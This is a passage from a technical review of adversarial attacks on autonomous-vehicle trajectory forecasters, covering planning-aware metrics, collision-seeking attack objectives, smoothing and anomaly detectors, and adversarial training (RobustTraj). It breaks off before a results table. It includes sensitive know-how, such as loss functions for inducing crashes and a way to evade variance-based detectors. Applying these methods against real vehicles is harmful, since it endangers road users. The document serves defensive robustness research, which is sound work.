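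Errors that change the plan cause two kinds of harm. In a false positive, the ego vehicle expects a conflict that doesn't happen, and brakes or swerves unnecessarily. In a false negative, it misses a real conflict and reacts late or not at all. ADE and FDE don't distinguish between the two because they measure the size of an error but not its direction.

### Weighting errors by their effect on the plan

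In *Injecting Planning-Awareness into Prediction and Detection Evaluation*, Ivanovic and Pavone (2021) proposed planning-informed metrics, which give more weight to errors about road users who matter to the plan. The metrics are based on a cost function, a formula that gives better plans lower values. The cost rises when the ego vehicle strays from the lane centre, points away from the lane's direction, is far from its goal, or steers or accelerates hard. It also rises when the vehicle is close to another road user, or when the forecasts imply that it soon will be.

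If $c$ is the cost and $\hat{y}_i$ is the forecast for agent $i$, the planning sensitivity $g_i$ measures how much the cost would change if that forecast moved slightly. One version of the planning-informed ADE for $N$ agents is

$$\text{PI-ADE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(1+\frac{g_i}{\sum_j g_j}\right)\mathrm{ADE}_i, \qquad g_i = \left\lVert \frac{\partial c}{\partial \hat{y}_i} \right\rVert$$

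Suppose a car behind the ego vehicle has a sensitivity of 0 and a car alongside has 0.9, so their weights are 1 and 2. Forecaster A is 4 m wrong about the car behind and 1 m wrong about the car alongside. Forecaster B is 1 m wrong about the car behind and 4 m wrong about the car alongside. Both have an ADE of 2.5 m, but the PI-ADE is 3.0 m for A and 4.5 m for B.

The weight never falls below 1, so harmless errors still count in full. Correcting Forecaster A's harmless 4 m error would improve its score more than correcting its dangerous 1 m error.

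A simpler approach would be to run a planner on the forecasts and again on the true futures, then compare the two plans. Ivanovic and Pavone avoid this because the result would depend on the planner. Instead, they set the weights of the cost terms so that the paths human drivers took in 128 nuScenes scenes came out as good plans. But dependence on the planner is hardly a drawback for a manufacturer, because its own planner will control the braking.

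The learned cost reproduced human driving fairly well. The plan's maximum deviation from the human's path, averaged over validation scenes, was 0.59 m along one axis and 0.66 m along the other. Without the forecasts, these distances were 0.63 m and 0.70 m. The forecasts reduced each by only 4 cm, probably because the recordings contain few situations in which a driver has to anticipate someone else's move.

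Ivanovic and Pavone also show that distance is a poor substitute for sensitivity, because the road users closest to the ego vehicle are often people on the pavement, who have no effect on its plan.

In one simulated scene, two vehicles approach each other head-on. One forecast veers into the ego vehicle's path and another veers away from it, and both have an ADE of 0.075 m. The sensitivity is 0.90 for the first forecast, 0.21 for the second and 0.57 for the true future. The weight in this test is 1 plus any amount by which a forecast's sensitivity exceeds that of the true future, which gives 1.33 for the first forecast and 1 for the second. The second forecast's PI-ADE is therefore 25% lower than the first's, which is the difference Ivanovic and Pavone report.

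This weighting has a serious gap because it gives no extra weight to the forecast that veers away, which is a false-negative error that understates the danger of a head-on collision. A tester could close the gap by using the absolute difference between the forecast's sensitivity and the true future's. The two weights would then be 1.33 and 1.36.

In Cao and colleagues' attack on nuScenes, planning-informed ADE (PI-ADE) rose by 40–53%, while ADE rose by 70–85%. When the attacker's current state had to stay as recorded, PI-ADE rose by 11–16%. PI-ADE plausibly rose less than ADE because much of the added error concerned road users who mattered little to the ego vehicle's plan.

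Only the percentages are comparable here. With the weights above, PI-ADE can't be lower than ADE for the same agents, but Cao's group report a clean PI-ADE of 1.38 m and an ADE of 1.83 m for AgentFormer with a map, so they must have weighted or averaged the errors differently.

### Three misread manoeuvres

Zhang and colleagues worked through three scenes from Apolloscape in which GRIP++ was the forecaster and the attack had to last three seconds.

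| Effect of the attack | Largest shift allowed | Average error in the chosen direction, before and after | Consequence for the ego vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fakes a lane change by a car alongside | 0.5 m | 0.18 m, 1.27 m | brakes at 12 m/s² |
| Hides a real lane change into the ego vehicle's lane | 1 m | 0.61 m, 1.22 m | notices the lane change 2.5 s late |
| Fakes braking by a car 10 m ahead | 1 m | 0.22 m, 2.99 m | slows down |

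The first and third cases are false positives and the second is a false negative. The size of the error is a poor guide to the consequence. The largest error, 2.99 m, made the ego vehicle slow down, but Zhang's group do not report how hard it braked. An error of 1.27 m led to an emergency stop, although Zhang's group treat 1.85 m as the threshold for a real effect.

The braking in the first case follows from where the paths cross. The false forecasts crossed the ego vehicle's path at the first three time steps, and Apollo's planning code responds to such a crossing by trying to stop short of it. To stop from speed $v$ within distance $d$, a car must decelerate at

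$$a = \frac{v^2}{2d}$$

Zhang's group do not give the speed or the distance, but an example shows how the required braking depends on the stopping distance. A car travelling at 20 m/s has to brake at 12 m/s² to stop within 16.7 m, but at only 6 m/s² to stop within 33 m. The defence the group applied reduced the average error by 28%, to 0.91 m, and halved the deceleration to 6 m/s².

A small change in a forecast can have such a large effect because it changes when the paths cross. Suppose two cars travel side by side at 20 m/s, 2 m apart. If the forecast has the other car drifting toward the planner's car at 2.4 m/s, it closes the gap in 0.83 s, and the paths cross 16.7 m ahead. At 1.2 m/s they cross 33 m ahead. At 0.6 m/s closing the gap would take 3.3 s, which is beyond the three-second forecast, so the planner wouldn't brake.

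Few road cars can brake at 12 m/s², so the ego vehicle would brake as hard as its tyres allow and still overshoot the stopping point. The overshoot does no harm because the other car never changes lane. The danger is that the car behind hits the ego vehicle. Suppose both are travelling at 20 m/s when the ego vehicle brakes at 8 m/s², and the driver behind reacts after one second and brakes at 6 m/s². The driver behind needs a gap of at least 28 m to avoid a collision. If the ego vehicle had also braked at 6 m/s², 20 m would have been enough.

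In the second case, the car really was moving into the ego vehicle's lane. Without the attack, its forecast crossed the ego vehicle's path almost at once, but under attack the forecasts went straight ahead until the seventh time step. With 2.5 s less warning, a planner may have to brake hard or may not have enough room to avoid the car.

In these three cases, Zhang's group infer the planner's response from its published logic. Only their simulator test with Baidu Apollo involved a complete driving system, and they do not report how hard the car braked.

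### Searching for a collision

An attack can also aim for a collision directly. Schumann and colleagues compare two such objectives on the left turns of L-GAP, with Trajectron++ as the forecaster. The false-positive objective draws the forecast towards the ego vehicle:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{FP}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\min_{t}\lVert \hat{y}^{k,t} - y_{\mathrm{ego}}^{t}\rVert$$

Here $\hat{y}^{k,t}$ is the attacker's position at step $t$ in forecast $k$, and $y_{\mathrm{ego}}^{t}$ is the ego vehicle's recorded position. For each of the 100 forecasts, the search takes the distance between the two vehicles at the moment they are closest, and it tries to reduce the average of these distances.

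The false-negative objective, which Schumann's group introduced, tries to cause a real collision without changing the forecast:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{FN}} = \min_{t}\lVert \tilde{y}^{t} - y_{\mathrm{ego}}^{t}\rVert + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left\lVert \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(\hat{y}_{\mathrm{alt}}^{k,t} - \hat{y}_{\mathrm{rec}}^{k,t}\right)\right\rVert$$

The first term pulls the attacker's altered future $\tilde{y}$ into the ego vehicle's path. The second term is small when the forecast from the altered history, $\hat{y}_{\mathrm{alt}}$, stays close to the forecast from the recorded one, $\hat{y}_{\mathrm{rec}}$. Both attacks had to stay within the acceleration and curvature limits that keep the motion drivable.

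| Objective | ADE (m) | Largest shift of a past position (m) | Forecasts that hit the ego vehicle | Altered paths that hit the ego vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.115 | – | 1.5% | – |
| False positive | 0.446 | 0.36 | 2.1% | – |
| False positive, future also constrained | 0.295 | 0.21 | 2.0% | – |
| False negative | 0.123 | 0.07 | 1.8% | 72.3% |

The false-positive attack increased the forecast error but hardly changed the share of forecasts that ended in a collision. One reason may be that its objective rewards moving a forecast from 30 m to 20 m away from a collision as much as moving one from 10 m away to a direct hit. Saadatnejad's attack on pedestrian forecasters avoids this by giving little weight to pairs that are far apart. Schumann's group also point to the choice of scenes, which were all left turns across the path of a car going straight.

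The false-negative attack was far more successful. The altered path hit the ego vehicle in 72.3% of scenes, but only 1.8% of the forecasts did. The largest shift of a past position averaged 7 cm.

However, the 72.3% does not show that the forecaster is at fault in all of these scenes. The altered history is almost the same as the recorded one, so the collision comes mostly from what the attacker does after the forecast. The search could change the attacker's steering, and it could change the acceleration by up to 2 m/s² throughout the 1.2 s between the forecast and the end of its horizon, which moves the car about 1.5 m along its path. A forecaster can't tell from earlier motion that a driver will later decide to hit someone. The low ADE is also less reassuring than it looks, because ADE compares the forecast with the recorded future, which the attacker no longer follows.

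A useful control would be to run the same search but alter only the future, leaving the recorded history unchanged. If about as many paths hit the ego vehicle, altering the history made no difference, and the result mainly shows that the planner should leave room for more than the forecast path. Schumann's group report neither this test nor how many recorded paths hit the ego vehicle before the attack, although L-GAP contains some real collisions.

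The ego vehicle also drives a fixed path in this experiment. In practice it would make another forecast a tenth of a second later, with more evidence of what the attacker was doing. After half a second of extra acceleration, the attacker would be about 25 cm ahead of its expected position. The experiment can't show how soon a planner would detect this deviation or how much the ego vehicle could slow down before the impact.

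### What planners did with attacked forecasts

Cao and colleagues connected their attack to two planners. The first is rule-based and follows the centre of the lane. The second chooses among many candidate paths and uses model predictive control, which repeatedly optimises the vehicle's inputs over the next few seconds.

In the open-loop test, the ego vehicle made one six-second plan and followed it to the end. In the closed-loop test, it made a new plan every half second, and the attack had to mislead six successive forecasts. The table shows counts out of 150 scenes.

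| Planner | Test | Collisions | Left the drivable area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | open-loop | 26 (17%) | – |
| Rule-based | closed-loop | 12 (8%) | – |
| Model predictive control | open-loop | 10 (7%) | 43 (29%) |
| Model predictive control | closed-loop | 7 (5%) | 23 (15%) |

The harm depends on the planner as much as on the forecast. The rule-based planner stays in the middle of the lane, so it can't leave the road or dodge an oncoming car. The more flexible planner collided less often in the open-loop test but left the road in more than a quarter of scenes. The difference between 12 and 7 collisions in the closed-loop test could be due to chance.

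Replanning seems to help, since both planners had fewer failures. But the closed-loop attack was also harder to carry out, because one motion had to spoil six forecasts, and Zhang's results showed that errors shrink when an attack has to last. The results therefore don't show how much of the drop came from the planners recovering and how much came from the attack being weaker.

Cao's group do not report, in the main text or the appendix, how many collisions happened without an attack. There may have been some, because AgentFormer's clean forecasts were off by 3.81 m after six seconds, and a vehicle that follows one plan for that long without updating it could hit something even in ordinary traffic. The group also describe their 150 validation scenes as a subset, although the full validation set has 150 scenes.

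The surrounding traffic was a replay of the recording, so other drivers did not react to the ego vehicle. In one illustrated scene, the attack makes the ego vehicle stop, and another vehicle hits it from behind. A real driver might have braked in time, so replay probably exaggerates this kind of crash. It can also miss crashes, such as when a real driver would swerve to avoid the stopped vehicle and hit a third car.

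Three runs of each scene would show whether the forecast caused a crash:

1. The attacker drives the recorded history, and the planner uses the forecaster as usual.
2. The attacker drives the altered history, and the planner again uses the forecaster.
3. The attacker drives the altered history, but the planner receives the attacker's actual future in place of the forecast.

A crash that happens only in the second run is caused by the wrong forecast. If it also happens in the third run, the attacker's driving was itself dangerous. AdvDO's counts correspond only to the second run.

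The difference between the second and third runs matters because an altered history can also disturb the traffic directly. Cao's group estimated how strongly the attacker's motion affected the plans of road users within 5 m. This sensitivity rose by 2.33 on average with Zhang's attack and by 1.34 with AdvDO, or by 1.12 if the attacker's present state stayed as recorded.

### How well forecast error predicts driving

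Forecast error is also only weakly linked to driving performance when there is no attacker. *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* (Tran, Wu and colleagues, 2023) compared eight forecasters, from a constant-velocity rule to the transformer HiVT, in the SUMMIT simulator, where other road users react to the ego vehicle. It tested each forecaster with each of two planners on 50 routes of 50 m. One planner, RVO, looks only a short way ahead and makes one forecast per step. The other, DESPOT, searches many possible futures.

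The driving score is the average of three measures: how rarely the ego vehicle came within 1 m of someone, how fast it drove and how smoothly. If a lower ADE always meant better driving, the correlation between ADE and the driving score would be −1. Tran's group found no significant correlation between the driving score and ADE measured on a fixed dataset. Their published differences imply a correlation of about 0 with RVO and about +0.65 with DESPOT, where less accurate forecasters tended to result in better driving.

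Tran and colleagues attribute most of this mismatch to what they call the dynamics gap. The other cars in a recording do the same thing whatever the forecaster predicts, but on the road, a forecaster that makes the ego vehicle hesitate also changes what the others do. If the ego vehicle slows down, a car waiting to merge may go first, and the forecaster must predict a future that is not in the recording.

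When Tran's group measured ADE inside the simulator, the correlation moved to about −0.77 with RVO and −0.51 with DESPOT. They conclude that the dynamics gap accounts for 77.0% of the mismatch with RVO and 70.3% with DESPOT. These percentages can add up to more than 100%, because scoring the best of several forecasts would account for another 70% with RVO. The DESPOT correlation is not statistically significant, because with only eight forecasters its magnitude would have to exceed about 0.71.

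Counting only the road users who might affect the ego vehicle's plan shifted the correlation by only 0.17 with RVO and 0.20 with DESPOT, compared with 0.77 and 1.16 for measuring in the simulator. This method is cruder than weighting by sensitivity, and it shares a limitation with the planning-informed metrics: both score forecasts against recorded traffic that can't react.

Computation speed also mattered. The next table gives the driving scores with DESPOT when the simulation ran in real time and when it ran 10 or 30 times slower to give the planner more time to compute.

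| Forecaster | Time per forecast | Real time | 10 times slower | 30 times slower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 1 ms | 0.753 | 0.771 | 0.761 |
| Constant acceleration | 1 ms | 0.739 | 0.774 | 0.779 |
| LSTM | 10 ms | 0.644 | 0.753 | 0.766 |
| Social LSTM | 14 ms | 0.649 | 0.715 | 0.733 |
| HiVT | 24 ms | 0.616 | 0.730 | 0.753 |
| LaneGCN | 24 ms | 0.637 | 0.711 | 0.742 |
| Nearest neighbour | 224 ms | 0.526 | 0.648 | 0.692 |
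| Social nearest neighbour | 248 ms | 0.530 | 0.633 | 0.677 |

In real time, the two simplest rules drove best because they left the planner the most time to search. With 30 times as long to compute, the neural networks drove nearly as well. A defence that slows a forecaster could therefore make driving worse even if it reduces the forecaster's error under attack.

Tran's group did not test any attacks, so their results don't show that attacked forecasts are harmless. The eight forecasters made ordinary errors spread over many road users, whereas an attacker can concentrate a large error on the one car that matters most to the ego vehicle. The driving score is also only partly a measure of safety, because speed and comfort make up two thirds of it. The study does show that a tester can't infer a rise in danger from a rise in ADE without running the planner.

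### Newer closed-loop tests

Tests from 2025 or 2026 that attack only the forecaster and let the surrounding traffic react are hard to find. The closest recent work tests complete driving systems against aggressive road users. *FocalAD* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents an end-to-end model, a single network that turns camera images into a driving path and also forecasts other road users. The network estimates which five road users most influence the ego vehicle's decision. Training gives extra weight to forecast errors for these five, which applies the idea behind planning-informed metrics to training instead of scoring.

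On ordinary nuScenes data, this made almost no difference. The best-of-several ADE was 0.61 m, compared with 0.62 m for the earlier model SparseDrive, and the collision rate of the planned paths was 0.09% instead of 0.10%. The differences were larger on Adv-nuSc, a set of 156 generated scenes with sudden cut-ins, abrupt lane changes, tailgating and intrusions from the blind spot, where the collision rate was 15.6% lower than SparseDrive's and 41.9% lower than DiffusionDrive's. Two systems can therefore perform about equally well on recorded traffic and still differ noticeably in hard scenes.

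The cars in Adv-nuSc drive aggressively and create real conflicts, so a system can crash even with a correct forecast. The results therefore do not measure resistance to misleading histories. Sun's group also feeds information about the five most influential road users directly into the planning part of the network, so the lower collision rate may come from better planning rather than better forecasts.

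## Smoothing and detecting suspicious histories

The simplest defences smooth a history before the forecaster uses it, or detect histories that look wrong. They rely on a pattern Zhang and colleagues noticed in their own attacks, where the altered cars kept changing their acceleration, while most recorded cars sped up, slowed down or turned steadily. The pattern appeared whether or not the search used gradients, probably because both kinds of search shift positions one by one and neither favours smooth motion.

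Some ordinary drivers also change acceleration often. Any defence that relies on this pattern will therefore alter or flag some honest tracks.

### Four defences and their costs

Zhang's group tried four ways of using the pattern:

- Random augmentation. During training, they added random changes to half of the tracks, within the same limits as the attack, and doubled the maximum length of training.
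- Smoothing in training and use. The forecaster trains on smoothed tracks and receives smoothed tracks on the road.
- Smoothing in use only. This needs no retraining.
- Smoothing after detection. A detector checks each history, and only the ones it flags are smoothed.

They chose random changes over optimised attacks because adversarial training costs more and, in their view, generalises poorly from one attack goal to another.

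The smoother replaces each position with the average of itself and its two neighbours:

$$\bar{x}^{\,t} = \tfrac{1}{3}\left(x^{t-1} + x^{t} + x^{t+1}\right)$$

Like the smoothing in a tracker, this weakens zigzags but barely affects a steady drift.

Smoothing also distorts genuine tracks. When a car brakes at 3 m/s² and the data arrive at 2 Hz, each smoothed position lies 25 cm behind the true one. The formula doesn't cover the newest position, which has no successor. If the software keeps that position as recorded, the last step of the track becomes 25 cm too long, and the car appears to travel 0.5 m/s faster than it does. Lou's group found that the newest position is also the most useful one to an attacker.

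The tests used FQA, GRIP++ and Trajectron++ on Apolloscape. Zhang and colleagues report the results as percentages. The values in metres come from applying these percentages to the average ADE of the three forecasters, so they are only a rough guide.

| Defence | Error under attack | Clean error | Attacked ADE (m) | Clean ADE (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 6.6 | 1.9 |
| Augmentation, with smoothing in training and use | −26% | +11% | 4.9 | 2.1 |
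| Smoothing in use only | −13% | +28% | 5.8 | 2.4 |
| Smoothing after detection | −12% | +6% | 5.8 | 2.0 |

The paper's introduction gives the largest reduction as 28% rather than 26%. With either figure, the error under attack is still more than two and a half times the undefended model's error on clean data.

Smoothing tracks only at inference harms clean forecasts the most because the forecaster was trained on unsmoothed tracks. Retraining it on smoothed tracks avoids this mismatch.

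The benefit also depended on the model. Augmentation alone cut Trajectron++'s error under attack by 24%, which Zhang's group attributes to less overfitting. Smoothing helped FQA by damping false changes to the last two positions, which the model mainly relies on.

None of these defences would lower average error in normal traffic. Augmentation with smoothing lowers the overall average error in metres only if at least one history in nine is adversarial, and smoothing applied only at prediction time does so only if well over a third are. The reason to use a defence is therefore to prevent rare, dangerous errors, which these averages do not measure.

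### What a 27% false-alarm rate means on the road

Zhang and colleagues built two detectors. One is a support vector machine (SVM), which learns a boundary between two classes, using the size and direction of the acceleration. The other is a simple rule that flags a history if its acceleration varies too much over time. They set up both with normal tracks and randomly perturbed copies, so neither needed examples of real attacks. The rule worked better, catching 88% of adversarial histories and wrongly flagging 27% of normal ones, with similar accuracy for all three forecasters.

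With 20 tracks in view and a 27% false-alarm rate, the detector wrongly flags about five road users at each forecast. If one of the 20 is an attacker, only about one flag in seven is correct. If only one scene in 1,000 contains an attacker, there are about 6,000 false alarms for every correct one. A vehicle that braked for every flagged car would hardly move, so it needs a milder response, such as smoothing the flagged track.

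A short history makes false alarms hard to avoid. Six positions give only four acceleration values. If a driver holds a constant speed and then brakes at 3 m/s², the values are 0, 0, −3 and −3 m/s², with a variance of 2.25. If an attacker drives at constant speed but shifts one middle position forward by 0.3 m, the values are 1.2, −2.4, 1.2 and 0 m/s², with a variance of 2.16. A variance threshold low enough to catch this attacker also flags the driver who brakes.

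The detector limits the damage from smoothing. Smoothing every track raised the clean error by 28%, so smoothing 27% of them should raise it by about 8%, close to the 6% that Zhang's group measured. The detector also keeps almost all of smoothing's benefit, because it smooths 88% of the adversarial histories, though that benefit was small.

### Repeating the tests on other forecasters

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks*, tested the same defences on nuScenes. The table shows AgentFormer's ADE in metres for the best of five forecasts. Both attacks could move positions by up to 0.5 m. The stronger one had no limits on speed or acceleration, while Zhang's attack kept its usual limits.

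| Defence | Clean | Stronger attack | Zhang's attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.86 | 5.09 | 2.62 |
| Augmentation | 2.10 | 4.35 | – |
| Smoothing in training and use | 2.11 | 4.19 | – |
| Smoothing in use only | 2.40 | 4.43 | – |
| Augmentation, with smoothing in training and use | 2.17 | 4.14 | 2.72 |
| Smoothing after detection | 2.08 | 4.45 | 2.58 |

The results under the stronger attack resemble the earlier ones. Smoothing applied only when the model was in use cut the attacked error by 13% and raised the clean error by 29%, almost exactly as on Apolloscape. Detection raised the clean error by 12%, more than before.

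Under Zhang's attack, the defences gave almost no benefit. AgentFormer with augmentation and smoothing had a slightly higher error than with no defence. The attack added 0.55 m to its error instead of 0.76 m, but the loss of clean accuracy cancelled this gain. Smoothing probably helps little because limits on acceleration already remove much of the jerkiness.

The retest may not match the original exactly, because Cao and colleagues describe the augmentation as using adversarial examples, whereas Zhang's group added random changes. For a smaller version of AgentFormer and a 1 m limit, augmentation with smoothing did reduce the error under Zhang's attack, from 4.61 m to 4.04 m.

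### Detectors that learn from the whole scene

A detector that uses only acceleration ignores the road and the other cars. Jiao, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Representation for Anomaly Detection of Vehicle Trajectories*, include both by training a network on ordinary forecasting and giving their detectors the 128 numbers it computes from the tracks and the map.

The first detector must be trained on examples of attacks. A second network reduces the 128 numbers to 32, and is trained to place ordinary scenes close together and adversarial scenes far from them. An SVM then separates the two groups.

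The other detector uses an autoencoder trained to reconstruct histories from ordinary traffic only, so a large reconstruction error suggests that a history is abnormal. The autoencoder's latent vector, like the one in Bai's later attack, has separate numbers for the time gap and the driver's intention.

Jiao's group created the adversarial histories with Zhang's method on Argoverse and Argoverse 2. The table gives each detector's ROC AUC, which is the chance that it scores a random adversarial history as more suspicious than a random normal one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. "General" attacks are designed to cause a large error in any direction.

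| Detector | Trained on attacks | Argoverse, general | Argoverse, sideways | Argoverse 2, general | Argoverse 2, sideways |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM on accelerations | yes | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Scenes pulled together or pushed apart | yes | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| One-class SVM on tracks | no | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Autoencoder | no | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.79 |

In this study, acceleration was a poor indicator of attacks, even for a detector trained on them. The sampling rate may be the reason, since ordinary tracking errors produce much larger false accelerations at Argoverse's 10 Hz than at Apolloscape's 2 Hz, and these can hide an attacker's changes. However, Jiao's group did not test the variance rule, which had beaten the SVM in the earlier study.

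The best detector's high scores call for some caution. The only attacks in the test set were ones that had worked, causing an ADE above 5 m or a sideways error above 1.5 m. Judging by the results of the near-random detectors, roughly a quarter of the test histories were adversarial, far more than on any real road. Jiao and colleagues also report an impossible figure, an F1 score of 0.99 for sideways attacks on Argoverse 2 when the detector catches 80% of attacks. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of attacks caught and the share of flags that are correct, so it can't exceed 0.89 in that case.

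A detector trained on known attacks may also miss new kinds. When the best detector had trained only on sideways attacks, its ROC AUC on general attacks fell from 0.93 to 0.89. At the setting that catches 80% of attacks, the share of flags that were correct, calculated from the F1 scores, fell from 82% to 62%.

Fan, Wang and Li presented an unsupervised detector for adversarial histories in 2024. Schumann and colleagues (2026) describe it as the exception in a field with very little work on countermeasures, but give no detection or false-alarm rates for it. Fan, Wang and Li also designed an attack, described in *Adversarial Attack on Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles with Generative Adversarial Networks* (2024), in which they train a network to produce the false histories. In such a set-up, this network is normally trained against a detector, a second network that learns to tell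 generated examples from real ones.

Other work looks for abnormal driving in general. *A Benchmark for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Multi-Agent Trajectories* (Wiederer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2022) compares 11 methods on 160 test sequences in which simulated cars drive abnormally among replayed real traffic. A method that finds reckless drivers may still miss a car that strays 20 cm from its normal path. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Multi-Agent Trajectory Prediction via Transformer-Based Models* (2026) applies transformers, a newer type of network, to anomaly detection.

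Few recent studies seem to test detectors on adversarial histories. The 2025 review *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* lists augmentation, adversarial training and a causal method among the defences for forecasters, but no detector. *DTP-Attack* claims that its small changes make detection less likely, but Li's group did not test any detector and left detection to future work.

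### Attacks that change speed smoothly

A detector that looks for uneven acceleration can easily catch attacks that move positions one by one. In a history of 12 positions at 10 Hz, as in L-GAP, shifting a single position by 10 cm changes three accelerations by 10, −20 and 10 m/s². If the car otherwise drives steadily, the variance over the ten accelerations is 60. The attack that Schumann and colleagues built from control inputs, however, can change each acceleration by at most 2 m/s². Alternating between +2 and −2 m/s² adds a variance of 4, and adding 2 m/s² at every step adds none.

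Some attacks may produce histories that vary less than those of real traffic. The histories that Yin and colleagues rebuild show a car at constant speed, so a rule that flags high variance would probably miss many of them.

No published study seems to have measured how much detection drops for such attacks. Schumann and colleagues write that attacks on control inputs are "not easily detectable by simple filters", but do not test one. The nearest evidence comes from two of Zhang's case studies, which used augmentation and smoothing in training. The defence worked against the fake braking, where the attacker's speed fluctuated, but failed against the attack that hid a real lane change, because that false history was smooth for most of its length.

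Researchers also have not fully tested these defences against an attacker who knows about them. Zhang's group gave their attacker full knowledge of the defence and included the smoother in each round of the search, which makes their gains from smoothing more credible. But they do not describe a search that tries to stay below the detector's threshold, so the 88% may be too high for an attacker who tries to evade detection. Jiao and colleagues did not test an informed attacker. Cao and colleagues argue that smoothing and augmentation are less effective against attacks designed with the defence in mind, but they do not explain how their own search accounted for the detector.

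An attacker should be able to evade the variance rule easily by adding the variance to the loss as a penalty. The detector then becomes another constraint on the attack search, and its value depends on how much forecast error an attack can still cause below the threshold. To measure this, a tester could fix the detector's false-alarm rate and report the forecast error caused by the histories it misses. The test could compare three attacks, one on positions, one on control inputs, and one on control inputs with the penalty.

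## Adversarial training of forecasters

In adversarial training, developers attack the forecaster during training and adjust its weights so that it makes the right forecast anyway. Smoothing and detection leave the weights unchanged, so an attacker who gets past them faces the same fragile network. Saadatnejad's group did a short version of adversarial training with pedestrian histories, and Bahari's group did something similar with bent roads.

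If $F_\theta$ is the forecaster with weights $\theta$, $\ell$ the training error and $C$ the set of allowed changes, the goal over $n$ training scenes is

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\delta_i\in C}\ \ell\big(F_\theta(X_i+\delta_i),\,Y_i\big)$$

The inner part looks for the change $\delta_i$ that misleads the current network most in scene $i$. The outer part adjusts the weights so that the network does as well as possible on those worst cases. In practice, training alternates between the two:

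1. Take a batch of recorded scenes.
2. Run a few steps of PGD to find a harmful history for each scene.
3. Adjust the weights to reduce the error on the altered histories, with the recorded futures as the correct answers.
4. Repeat with the next batch. The search has to start again each time, because the weights have changed.

### What makes forecasting awkward

Adversarial training comes from image classification, where a slightly altered picture of a cat still shows a cat. In trajectory prediction, altering a car's history can change the correct forecast. If the search makes a car appear to drift left at 0.8 m/s but the car goes straight in the recorded future, step 3 trains the network to ignore a drift that, in another car, would be the start of a real lane change.

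Adversarial training cannot remove all of the error. Suppose two cars drive at steady speeds of 9 and 11 m/s, and the forecaster receives four positions half a second apart. By moving each position at most 0.75 m, an attacker can make both histories show the same car at 10 m/s, so the forecaster has to return the same forecast for both. Over the next six seconds the real cars are 8 m apart on average, so a single forecast has an average error of at least 4 m for one of them. A forecaster that returns several futures can include one near each car, which lowers its best-of-several error, but it still cannot tell which car it is observing.

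Many forecasters also sample randomly. AgentFormer, for example, draws random numbers from a distribution that depends on the history and turns each draw into one predicted future. A gradient computed on a draw that produces a left turn may be useless for a draw that produces a straight path. When that happens, the search finds weak attacks, and the network trains on histories that barely mislead it.

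Finally, the network can learn to ignore its input. In *Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks*, Cao and colleagues trained a network to complete a handwritten digit from its top-left quarter. After training on adversarially altered quarters, the network drew much the same digits whatever quarter it received. A forecaster that did the same would be hard to mislead but would predict poorly in normal traffic.

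### RobustTraj, one component at a time

Cao's group built a training method, RobustTraj, with a remedy for each of these technical problems:

- The deterministic attack replaces the random draws with the mean of their distribution while the search runs. Every step of PGD then works on the same forecast.
- A penalty on the encoding discourages the network from representing the altered history very differently from the recorded one.
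- A clean-data term adds the ordinary training error on the unaltered history.
- Augmentation adds new drivable scenes. A bicycle model pushes each agent's recorded path forward, back, left or right, while a penalty discourages collisions and a cap keeps the agent in its lane.

With $f$ as the part of the network that encodes the history, the weights minimise

$$\ell(X+\delta,\,Y)\;+\;\ell(X,\,Y)\;+\;0.1\,\lVert f(X+\delta)-f(X)\rVert$$

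where $\delta$ comes from the deterministic attack. The experiments use nuScenes and score the best of five forecasts. The attack may change each coordinate of a past position by up to 0.5 m or 1 m, with no limit on speed or acceleration. According to the group's replies to the conference reviewers, posted as *CoRL'22 RobustTraj Rebuttal* (2022), it may also alter every vehicle in the scene, which makes it a harsher test than one hostile driver.

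The table shows the ADE, in metres, of a smaller version of AgentFormer without a map as each component is added in turn. The clean figures are for the models trained with the 0.5 m limit.

| Training | Clean | Attack up to 0.5 m | Attack up to 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.05 | 6.86 | 11.53 |
| Plain adversarial training | 2.75 | 5.44 | 9.20 |
| Deterministic attack | 2.61 | 3.88 | 4.35 |
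| and encoding penalty | 2.29 | 3.76 | 4.28 |
| and clean-data term | 2.23 | 3.71 | 3.83 |
| and augmentation | 2.14 | 3.69 | 3.82 |

The deterministic attack accounts for about nine tenths of the gain in robustness over plain adversarial training. The other components mostly recover clean accuracy, and the encoding penalty recovers the most. Augmentation improves clean accuracy slightly and robustness hardly at all.

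On the full AgentFormer, RobustTraj cut the error under the 0.5 m attack by 46%, from 5.09 m to 2.73 m, and raised the clean error by only 3%, from 1.86 m to 1.91 m. The 3% slightly understates the increase in clean error, because the ordinary model was trained without the extra scenes. In the *AdvDO* experiments, the same kind of augmentation lowered AgentFormer's clean ADE from 1.83 m to 1.69 m without adversarial training. If it improved the ordinary model as much here, RobustTraj's clean error would be about 11% higher than that model's.

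Cao's group also compare RobustTraj with the smoothing and augmentation defences, but their figures for the improvement don't agree. The figure is 21% in the abstract and 45% in the text, while the results give 34% for the 0.5 m attack and 57% for the 1 m attack.

The defended model is still far from safe under attack. With the 1 m limit, the defense lowered the off-road rate from 30% to 7% and the miss rate from 88% to 51%. The miss rate remains this high even though it counts only the best of five forecasts.

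### Whether the robustness carries over

A defended model has to be tested with a new attack, because histories that caused errors before retraining may not cause them afterwards. Cao's group tested with 20 steps of PGD, after which their attack stopped getting stronger. Their set-up suggests that they ran a new search against each trained model, but they do not say so. The test search follows the same deterministic path as the training search, so it may favour RobustTraj over models trained on other attacks.

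They also used Zhang's attack. The table gives ADE in metres for the full AgentFormer.

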